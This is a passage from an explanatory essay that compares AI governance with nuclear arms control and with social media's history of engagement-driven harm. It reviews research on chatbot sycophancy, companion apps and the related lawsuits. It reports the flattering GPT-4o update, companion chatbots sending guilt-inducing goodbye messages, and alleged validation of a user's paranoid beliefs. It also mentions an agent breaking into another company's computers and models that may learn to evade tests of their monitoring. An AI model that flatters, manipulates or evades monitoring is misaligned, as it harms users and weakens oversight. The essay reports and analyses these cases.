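People who want international rules for AI still often cite nuclear precedents. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, list nuclear weapons among the global risks the world has already governed. In November the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to agree within a year on a framework with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN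 chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. But the summit in Barbados where he spoke did not aim to produce a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

The IAEA is the most popular model for an international AI agency. Scholars in Hatz's review object that it has had trouble enforcing its own rules, that software is harder to monitor than uranium, and that AI changes faster than such institutions. Röhrlich adds that the IAEA always had purposes besides safety. When President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953, he also wanted to promote nuclear technology and shape the rules to suit the United States. If governments and companies founded an AI agency for similar reasons, it might make deployment look respectable without making it much safer.

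A deeper problem is that inspectors would not know what to measure. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish the forbidden SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) use this example in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* to show that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check. Interpretability can't yet provide anything so conclusive. An inspector with full access to a model would find billions of numbers and no agreed way to predict its behaviour from them. The lack of understanding that makes people want an IAEA for AI would therefore also limit what such an agency could do.

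Fujimoto and Benz still think nuclear arms control is a good starting point, because rival superpowers built trust when the stakes were very high. But such agreements can lapse. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

Inspectors could count computer chips more easily. Developers need huge numbers of advanced chips to train the most capable models, few companies can make these chips, and the United States and China have more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. Several scholars therefore want governments to control chips much as they control uranium. One of these scholars, Mauricio Baker, argues that this could make an AI treaty about as easy to verify as some successful nuclear agreements, if governments develop the verification methods in advance.

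Unlike nuclear material, chips give off no radiation, so they are harder to detect. Klyman and Piliero say that the chip maker Nvidia has repeatedly got around American export controls. And if someone steals or publishes a trained model, other people can run it without the chips needed to train it, a problem with no equivalent in a nuclear programme. Chip controls look like the most practical of the nuclear-inspired remedies, but they are mainly useful for slowing down or licensing the training of new models, and can't be used to check whether a model is safe.

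According to UA.News' *OpenAI proposes limits for superintelligent AI*, OpenAI proposed in November that the whole industry accept limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, as a possible condition for going ahead. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. This resembles a principle of nuclear safety regulation that some works in Hatz's review recommend for AI, under which developers must show that certain risks stay below a set level. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk partly from how often its pumps and valves fail, but AI developers would have to rely on tests of their monitoring, which a model may learn to evade.

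## What was known about social media's effects on its users, and when?

The harm from social media is much harder to measure than the harm from the atomic bomb, which killed tens of thousands of people on the first day it was used in war. Billions of people use social media, most of them without obvious injury, and teenagers become depressed for many reasons. Researchers who have tried to measure the harm have mostly found small average effects, and they still disagree about how much harm is missed by looking at averages. Harari, Harris and Raskin were more certain, writing in their "first contact" essay that everyone knew about the harm. Social media companies also did their own research and kept some of it private.

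### How a ranked feed works

More posts are available to a user each day than she could ever read, so a program decides which come first. For each post, it predicts how likely she is to like it, comment on it or share it. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

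In 2018 Facebook changed the weights it used to rank posts, to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal published in 2021, a like was now worth 1 point and a substantial comment 30. The formula did not measure whether users were glad to have seen a post. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of leaving a substantial comment on it. The photo scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. A political post that annoys her might have a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a substantial comment, so it scores 0.05 + 1.2 = 1.25 and appears above the photo.

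Engineers choose the weights, but machine learning produces the predictions from records of users' past behaviour. The companies also test small changes on random groups of users and tend to keep those that increase use. Tuning a product to increase the time or attention users give it is called engagement optimisation. Engineers understand this mechanism better than they do a language model, because they wrote down what the program should maximise. They have much less information about its direct effects on users. A rise in comments shows up in the company's records within days, whereas a change in someone's mental health may take months and leave no clear trace there.

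Social media's main features arrived over more than a decade. Facebook opened at Harvard in 2004 and added its News Feed in 2006. In the same year Raskin designed infinite scroll, which keeps loading posts so the user never reaches the bottom of the page. Facebook added its like button in 2009. In 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that held people's attention for longer, and in 2016 Instagram and Twitter started ranking their feeds. TikTok, which spread around the world from about 2018, mainly shows videos by strangers, chosen by a program that predicts what the user will watch. A study of Facebook in 2005 and a study of TikTok in 2025 therefore examine quite different products.

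### An experiment on 689,003 people

The first famous experiment on a feed's effects came from Facebook. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes how the company altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week in January 2012. It withheld some of their friends' posts, choosing ones with positive words for one group and ones with negative words for another. Software then counted the emotional words in what the users wrote.

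People who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly more negatively, and people who saw fewer negative posts wrote slightly more positively. The largest change was about one emotional word in a thousand, or 0.02 standard deviations. If 100 people were lined up from least to most cheerful, an effect that size would move the person in the middle by less than one place. Kramer and colleagues pointed out that across Facebook's users even a tiny effect could amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. But they measured emotion by counting words, and people may copy their friends' tone without sharing their feelings.

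Few of the users knew they were in an experiment. The journal later published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* about informed consent and users' lack of a chance to opt out. The experiment matters here mainly because it shows that by 2012 Facebook could test how its feed affected people on a scale no university could approach. Outside researchers had to rely on surveys unless the company cooperated, so some of the ignorance that followed came from a lack of access.

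### Surveys of teenagers

By the late 2010s many surveys had linked teenagers' screen use to unhappiness, but the results depended heavily on how researchers analysed the data. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, Orben and Przybylski (2019) warned that researchers can analyse a large survey in millions of ways, and that anyone who tries enough of them will find something statistically significant. Orben and Przybylski therefore ran a great many defensible analyses on three large American and British datasets, covering 355,358 people, and looked at the whole range of results.

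Technology use was associated with lower wellbeing, but it explained at most 0.4% of the differences in wellbeing between teenagers. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Someone who guessed that every heavier-than-average user was less happy than average would be right about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 by tossing a coin. Scientific American reported that in one of the surveys, the association with wellbeing was 2.7 times as strong for smoking marijuana and 4.3 times as strong for being bullied as it was for technology use.

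The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt objected that this analysis mixed social media with television and games, and girls with boys. Haidt puts the correlation for girls and social media at around 0.15 to 0.20, which would make the same guess right about 55 or 56 times in 100. Even that larger correlation can't show whether heavy use makes girls unhappy, unhappy girls spend more time on their phones, or both.

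Later reviews have not changed the picture much. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, note that reviews of reviews have found only small associations. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, a study that followed young Australians, attributes some of the inconsistency in findings to poor methods, including an early focus on total screen time. Lim, Cheng and Lim (2026), in *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media*, also reject a simple screen-time model and think the risk depends more on how vulnerable a young person is and what their feed shows them.

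### What happens when people stop

An experiment can separate cause from effect in a way a survey can't. Before the 2018 midterm elections, Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow recruited 2,743 American Facebook users and asked how much they would want to be paid to leave the site for four weeks. About 61% would accept less than $102. The researchers paid a random group of these people to deactivate their accounts and compared them with the rest.

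The results, published in 2020, showed that people who left Facebook gained about an hour a day and spent more time offline, including with friends and family. Their wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move the middle person in a line of 100, ranked by wellbeing, up about four places. They also knew less about the news, and their political views became less polarised, by 0.16 standard deviations. But participants knew they had quit, and may have reported feeling better because they expected to. The experiment also left out people who wanted more than $102 to quit, who may be the most attached to the site.

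Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin studied what happened to students' mental health when a whole community joined Facebook. The site had spread from college to college between 2004 and 2006, so they compared surveys from colleges that already had it with surveys from colleges that didn't yet. Using more than 430,000 responses, they estimated in 2022 that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, enough to move a student in the middle of a ranking of 100 down about three places. They put this at roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job.

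This is some of the best evidence that social media can cause harm, but it doesn't suggest that the ranked feed is the cause. For most of the period in which only some colleges had Facebook, the site had no News Feed and its users had no smartphones. The three economists think students felt worse because they compared themselves with their peers. If so, engagement optimisation didn't create the problem, though it may have made it worse.

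### The 2020 election experiments

Before the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on a series of experiments about politics. The first papers came out in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. One experiment replaced the ranked feeds of more than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users with posts in chronological order for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts, including more from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes did not detectably change.

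Two other experiments on Facebook, each with more than 23,000 users, had similar results. One removed posts that other people had reshared, and the other cut the number of posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. In the second, the researchers could rule out changes in attitudes larger than about 0.12 standard deviations. That excludes a large effect over three months, but not one the size of the gain in wellbeing from quitting Facebook in 2018.

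The experiments also coincided with emergency measures that Meta had introduced around the election to reduce misinformation in its ranked feed, as Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024. The academics may therefore have tested a milder feed than usual. In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues did find an effect using a different method, a browser extension that reordered the feeds of 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter). After ten days, seeing fewer posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents had made users about two degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale. Whether feeds polarise people is therefore still an open question, and what a feed shows probably matters more than whether a program ranks it.

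The same project also paid users to deactivate Facebook or Instagram in two experiments with more than 35,000 participants. One group stayed off the platform for six weeks and the other for only the first week. In 2025 the researchers reported that six weeks without Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and six weeks without Instagram improved it by 0.041. Either change would move a person at the median up by about two percentile points. The benefit from leaving Instagram seemed to be mainly among women under 25, although the researchers treated that result as exploratory.

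### Why the studies disagree

A small average effect can hide severe harm to a minority. If leaving a platform raised the wellbeing of one user in ten by a large amount, 0.6 standard deviations, and did nothing for the others, the average gain would be 0.06, the same as in the Facebook experiment. In 2020, Ine Beyens and colleagues looked for such differences between users by questioning 63 Dutch teenagers several times a day. After browsing other people's posts, 46% tended to feel better, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse. These percentages are rough because the sample was so small.

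A second difficulty is that experiments on individuals miss any harm that works through the whole group. A girl who quits Instagram alone may miss invitations and still hear about the posts at school. If all her friends quit together, they might start meeting in person. In 2023, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they valued TikTok. On average, the students wanted $59 to give it up for four weeks while others stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, themselves included, to give it up. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin came closer to measuring group-wide harm because they studied whole colleges that joined Facebook at once.

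Much of the survey evidence also relies on people's guesses about their own use. In 2021 Douglas Parry and colleagues combined studies that had both self-reports and device records, and found a correlation of only 0.38 between the two. Random errors make a real association look weaker, so if all the error were random, the correlation of 0.06 in Orben and Przybylski's analysis would rise to about 0.17 with accurate records. But the errors are probably not random. People who feel bad about their habits may overestimate their use, which would make the association look stronger than it is.

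Researchers now have better records of social media use. A study in the medical journal JAMA used data collected between 2020 and 2025 from the phones of 1,803 young Android users, according to naTemat's *Meta ma odciąć nastolatkom Instagram w nocy. Badacze już wiedzą, dokąd uciekną*. Facebook and Instagram took up about a fifth of their social media time, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube took up the rest. An experiment in which people give up Facebook is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a teenager gave up all social media.

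### Australia's age limit

On 10 December 2025 Australia began requiring large platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Most of these children have not left so far, so the law has not provided what could have been the best test yet of what happens when a whole age group leaves social media.

Researchers at the University of Newcastle followed 408 adolescents from before Australia's social media ban for under-16s took effect until three months afterwards. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Some used fake or borrowed accounts. eSafety, the online safety regulator, found a larger change in its own evaluation, *Early days, early insights* (2026). The share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, as Sinha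 (2026) reports in *Most Australian under-16s' social media accounts unaffected by ban, regulator says*. But many children can watch without an account. Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia’s Social Media Ban* reports that use of any kind fell from 85.9% to 81.5%, and that roughly half of those who still had accounts said no platform had checked their age.

These figures measure whether companies and children obeyed the law in its first three months. They can't show whether leaving social media improves mental health, because so few children left. Louise Holly, a health policy researcher at the University of Geneva, told Internazionale (*I divieti contro i social media funzionano?*, 2026) that it was unrealistic to expect habits to change in three months. eSafety plans to follow more than 4,000 children and families for two years, which may give a better answer if enforcement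 improves.

### Haidt and his critics

Haidt made the best-known case against social media in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). Between 2010 and 2021, the share of American teenagers who reported an episode of major depression in the past year more than doubled, and trends were similar in other countries. Haidt attributes much of the rise to a "phone-based childhood", which he says replaced play and time with friends, cut into sleep, broke up attention and encouraged compulsive use. He thinks social media harms girls more than boys. Because a child who is the only one off social media gets left out, he wants families and governments to act together, with no smartphones before high school, no social media before 16 and no phones in schools.

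The timing fits, but other things also changed after 2010, including how often American doctors screened teenagers for depression. In some countries teenagers took up smartphones without a similar decline in mental health. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, wrote in *Nature* in 2024 that researchers had searched for the large effects Haidt describes and found small and mixed ones. Where they found an association, existing problems often led to heavier use. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, combined 27 experiments and found an average effect he could not distinguish from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch replied that Ferguson had mixed studies of one day's abstinence, which may only produce withdrawal, with studies lasting weeks, which tend to show a benefit.

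Part of the dispute is about who has the burden of proof. In 2023 the US Surgeon General warned that nobody could yet conclude that social media was safe enough for children. Later that year a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed much the same research and said that it did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level, and both statements can be true. Haidt argues that social media companies should have to show that their products are safe, as the maker of a new drug must, and that waiting until 16 would do children little harm if he is wrong. His critics think the harm could be considerable for those who depend on the platforms for support, such as isolated or disabled teenagers.

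Haidt's theory goes further than the evidence. The experiments make it likely that social media harms some users, and they are poor at detecting the group effects he emphasises. But no study has shown that social media caused most of the rise in teenage depression, and an effect that moves a user two to four places in a line of 100 people would not be enough to double the rate of depression.

### What the companies knew

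Academics had less information than the companies. In 2017 Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, told Axios that Facebook's founders had set out to take up as much of people's time as possible by exploiting a weakness in human psychology. He said they "understood this consciously. And we did it anyway." He was describing the aim of the design, and said he did not know what it was doing to children's brains.

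More specific evidence came out in September 2021, when the Wall Street Journal published documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before leaving Facebook. In an internal slide from 2019, Facebook employees wrote that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook responded that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that on most of the other problems in the survey, more girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Facebook also correctly noted that asking teenagers what caused their distress is a weak way to find out, though it had the data and the users to run a better study.

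According to court filings that became public in November 2025, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 on Project Mercury, a study of what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. Those who stopped reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves less with others. Meta ended the project without publishing the results. The company says the method was flawed because participants' beliefs about social media could have influenced their answers. That criticism is fair, and it applies to every deactivation experiment, including published academic ones. According to the filings, some of Meta's own researchers thought the results were valid, and one compared keeping quiet about them with the behaviour of tobacco companies.

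The companies also had warnings about particular features. Duffy reports in *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* that documents at a 2026 trial showed Meta allowed "beauty" filters, which alter a user's face, after employees and 18 experts had raised concerns.

The documents also contain an early warning about an effect on the system as a whole. After Facebook changed the weights in 2018, political parties in Europe told the company that they had started posting more negative messages because those now spread further. One Polish party estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand users can't detect this effect, because the parties would write the same posts with or without the experiment.

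### The verdicts of 2026

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided the first of thousands of lawsuits by people who say that social media harmed them when they were young. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old named Kaley, had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood and blamed them for anxiety, distress about her body and suicidal thoughts. The jury found that Meta and YouTube were negligent, knew their design was dangerous, failed to warn of the risks and caused her substantial harm. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, which California allows only on clear evidence of malice, oppression or fraud.

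A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had found that Meta broke the state's consumer protection laws and failed to protect children from sexual predators, and set a penalty of $375 million. In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, most of it for treatment services for young people, according to the Associated Press's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

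The Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies appealed in July. Most of the later cases have ended without a verdict. In August, Meta agreed to pay nearly every American state and territory up to $18 billion and to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers, though $5 billion of the payment depends on the states reaching similar settlements with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. Also in August, an appeals court rejected the companies' attempt to use Section 230 to stop more than 3,000 lawsuits (Mion, *Meta, other companies must face thousands of lawsuits*, 2026). The second Los Angeles trial ended in early November, when Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled during jury selection. Novak Jones expects the next test trials to begin in March (*Snap settles with two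 teens during trial*, 2026).

The Los Angeles verdict does not scientifically establish that social media harmed the plaintiff. As in other civil cases, the jurors had to decide only whether the platforms were more likely than not a substantial cause of her problems. Meta blamed her difficult childhood, and no experiment could show how she would have turned out without Instagram. The settlements are even weaker evidence, because a company may settle to avoid an expensive trial. Four companies paid a Kentucky school district about $27 million without admitting wrongdoing, according to AFP's *Social Media Giants Paid $27m In US School Lawsuit Settlement* (2026).

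The verdict is consistent with the research, since a small average effect can include serious harm to one person. But the verdict supports only a narrow claim. Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist quoted in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who can't stop even though their use seriously impairs their lives, but she says it isn't for most children.

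The jury's finding that the companies knew is harder to reconcile with step 1 of the argument from analogy, which says that nobody understood the technology. Step 1 does fit the early years of social media. When Facebook spread through the colleges in 2004, and probably when the like button and ranked feeds followed, nobody had good evidence about how they would affect users. By about 2020, Meta had imperfect evidence of harm to some users. It was worth pursuing, but Meta chose not to publish it. The later years look more like the marketing of DES after the 1953 trials, and a rule of "understand it first" would have done little good unless someone had also made the company disclose what it found.

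## Do chatbots repeat the history of social media?

People who think chatbots are repeating the history of social media usually have this sequence in mind. A product spreads very fast. Its makers tune it by how much users like it or how long they stay, neither of which measures whether it does them good. The product harms a minority of users, researchers are slow to measure the harm, and laws come later still. Chatbots fit some of these steps much better than others.

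Chatbots clearly fit the first. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by April 2025, less than two and a half years after its release, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 8% did so every week.

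### Sanders and Schneier's argument

A year after the "first contact" essay, the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier compared AI with social media in more detail in *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024). They named five attributes of social media that had harmed society and that they thought AI shared: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopoly.

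Advertising led to some of social media's other problems. Early internet users expected websites to be free, so companies sold ads, which gave them a reason to hold people's attention and collect data about them. Sanders and Schneier expected AI companies to come under pressure to put ads into conversations. People have learned to scroll past the ads in search results, but they would struggle to tell whether a chatbot recommended a toaster for its quality or because the manufacturer paid. A personal assistant also needs a lot of information about its user. That information is valuable to advertisers and makes it hard for the user to switch to another assistant.

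The argument about advertising is the strongest of the five because advertising could affect chatbots the same way it affected social media. It applies only to the extent that a chatbot's owner depends on ads. The argument about monopoly is weaker. Sanders and Schneier want governments to use antitrust law to keep AI companies competing, but Harari, Harris and Raskin blamed competition for the hasty releases. With more competition, companies might treat their customers better but test their models less.

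Sanders and Schneier wrote in 2024 that it was not too late to act. They compared AI with social media again in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices* (December 2025), asking whether AI would end up controlling people, as they think social media did.

### How approval becomes flattery

A chatbot can come to serve the wrong goal without any advertising. Reinforcement learning favours answers that score well, and the score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. With only two signals, it might look like this:

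score = (weight of accuracy × accuracy) + (weight of approval × chance of a thumbs-up)

Suppose a user asks whether to leave her job to sell an invention that won't work. In this invented example, a frank answer rates 0.9 for accuracy and has a 30% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering answer rates 0.5 and has a 90% chance. If training gives accuracy a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, the frank answer scores 0.78 and the flattering one 0.58. If the weights are equal, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60, and training pushes the model towards flattery. Researchers use the term sycophancy for the resulting habit of telling users what they want to hear.

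OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

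The model had done well in tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured it. The company trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, which it later called the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first public explanation, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's own guidelines for its models had a whole section against sycophancy.

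This closely resembles Facebook's 2018 feed change, since both companies gave more weight to a user reaction they could count. But OpenAI reversed its change within days and published an explanation, while most of what outsiders know about Facebook's change came from documents an employee copied. OpenAI could act quickly because the flattery was obvious, and a smaller increase might have gone unnoticed for months.

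Other evidence suggests that the pressure towards flattery is general. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked to three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, mostly because it seemed to understand them best or was the easiest to talk to.

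Kirk and colleagues found that people at first rated chatbots that behaved like a friend 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than chatbots that kept their distance, but the gap shrank to 4 points after twenty conversations. A company that trains on reactions to single conversations would therefore overestimate how much its users want a chatbot that behaves like a friend.

Some companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, seem to pursue users' time more directly. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six of these apps. In five, the chatbot answered goodbyes with manipulative messages, such as ones that made the user feel guilty about leaving. These messages kept people talking longer.

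### What trials have found

In the best-known trial of a chatbot's effects on its users, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or any topic they chose.

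On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so something else, such as the season, might explain both changes. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day became lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. But the researchers did not assign how long people used it. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, though not for events during the month, such as a break-up, that could increase both loneliness and chatbot use. Comparisons between the randomly assigned groups gave small, mixed results. For example, people assigned personal topics ended up a little lonelier, but less dependent on the chatbot, than people who could choose any topic.

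Kirk and colleagues tested the effects of warmth, the chatbot behaviour that worries people most. They used an interpretability tool to adjust an openly available model's internal workings and make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, which the participants talked to every weekday for four weeks. The warmer versions made people sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. They had no detectable effect on emotional or social health, and the margins of error rule out a difference of more than about 0.1 standard deviations between warm and cold versions.

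About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that the warmer versions of the chatbot produced this pattern in one additional person for every 23 who used them. The pattern doesn't show that these people were addicted or that their lives got worse.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 participants spent 21 days either talking every day to Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. In a three-week trial of 1,364 Americans by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who discussed their problems with a sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than people who had a neutral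 one. The difference would move the middle person among 100 ranked by satisfaction down about eight places. People with the sycophantic chatbot did not spend less time with others.

The closest equivalent to the experiments in which people quit Facebook ran between May and July 2026. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 American ChatGPT users and blocked one group's access to AI assistants for two weeks and the other's for one day. The two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, or about four places in a line of 100 people ranked by loneliness, and met more people in person. Their mood and wider wellbeing did not detectably improve.

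More than 80% of these people used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, and only about 3% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that without it they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. If this is why they felt less lonely, a chatbot can isolate people simply by being useful, and making it less flattering would not prevent that.

The result is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues chose a sample size to detect an effect three times as large as the one they found. A fifth of the participants dropped out, more of them from the one-day group. Participants also knew how long they had gone without chatbots, a problem shared with the Facebook experiments.

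Observational studies have produced mixed results. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, another companion service, and 439 of them again about a year later. It reports that sustained companionship with AI predicted lower wellbeing, partly because people saw less of one another. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites similar findings, but also two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did.

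So far the average effects look small, much as they do for social media, but these trials could easily miss a rare and severe harm. If a chatbot led one user in 100,000 into a dangerous crisis, there would be 5,000 cases among 500 million users, but a trial with 2,000 people would have a 98% chance of including none.

Research has come sooner for chatbots than it did for social media. Zhao and colleagues ran their experiment less than four years after ChatGPT's release, while the large Facebook deactivation experiment of 2018 came 14 years after Facebook opened. OpenAI's researchers also helped publish the trial with MIT, whereas Meta ended Project Mercury without publishing. But *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) finds little research that can show whether chatbots cause changes in mental health. The trials last only a few weeks, and companies replace the models quickly.

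### The lawsuits

Most public claims of severe harm come from lawsuits and remain allegations. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents some of the plaintiffs, says it helped file the first suits over Character.AI's chatbots. Many later cases are about ChatGPT.

One lawsuit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Massachusetts*, a press release by the lawyers for his estate, says ChatGPT confirmed his paranoid beliefs over several months and told him that his risk of delusion was near zero. The complaint blames the model's sycophancy and its memory of earlier conversations. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge allowed the suit to continue alongside a separate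 one for the mother's estate. The judge did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to the deaths. A California state court has combined the mother's case with a dozen others.

Soelberg's conversations reportedly continued for months after OpenAI withdrew the April update. If the allegations are true, the problem was not confined to one faulty version. But he had a history of mental illness and alcohol abuse, so the lawyers will have to show that the chatbot made a difference.

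More lawsuits followed on October 14, 2026, when eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI, claiming that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Two days later, Tech Justice Law announced three more suits, including one by the family of a 15-year-old boy who died by suicide after about three months of conversations with ChatGPT.

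The boy's family is also represented by the Social Media Victims Law Center. To get around Section 230, people who sued social media companies blamed features the companies had designed, such as endless scrolling, rather than other users' posts. That approach led to the Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI likewise argue that the company chose a dangerous design and failed to make it safer.

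The legal argument that a product's design is harmful is partly easier to make against a chatbot than against social media, because the company's own model wrote the words, not another user. But it is also harder, because the design can't always be separated from the text. An endless feed works the same way whatever the posts say, while sycophancy exists only in what the model writes, so a court has to judge the text to judge the design.

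OpenAI also denies that product liability law applies to ChatGPT. Three suits in Florida seek to hold the company liable for a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their complaints, and in late November OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). If courts accept that ChatGPT isn't a product, claims of defective design would probably fail, but negligence claims like those the Los Angeles jury upheld might survive.

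### How chatbots differ from feeds

A company that sells subscriptions has less reason to keep people talking than one that sells advertising. A subscriber pays the same for ten minutes a day as for three hours, and longer conversations cost more to run. But the company still has a reason to please subscribers, because it needs them to renew. Free users may also see its product as a friend long before they pay for it.

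A conversation with a chatbot is private. A teenager can stop using a chatbot without losing touch with her classmates, and she doesn't see other people's more glamorous lives there. Political parties can't change what she reads by writing angrier posts. Experiments on individuals are therefore more informative about chatbots than about social media, where much of the harm may work through groups. These experiments could still miss some effects on other people. For example, a user who stops asking her colleagues for help also leaves them with less company.

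Because chatbot conversations are private, however, outsiders rarely see what a chatbot tells a person in a crisis, while they can read public posts on social media. Chatbot text also reaches public social networks. Schneier on Security cites Indiana University researchers who found more than 1,100 Twitter accounts that appeared to be using ChatGPT.

The largest difference between AI agents and social media is that agents can act. They can send messages, spend money or, as at Hugging Face, break into another company's computers, whereas a feed selects what a person sees. The history of social media offers almost no guidance about such actions. It helps in judging how chatbots affect the people who talk to them, but much less in judging the dangers that worried Coxon and Hubinger.

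### Early rules on design and liability

This comparison suggests setting rules while chatbots are still easy to change. Schneier on Security proposes several, including limits on advertising, more disclosure about how companies train their models, penalties for violations, and a right for users to take their data to a competitor.

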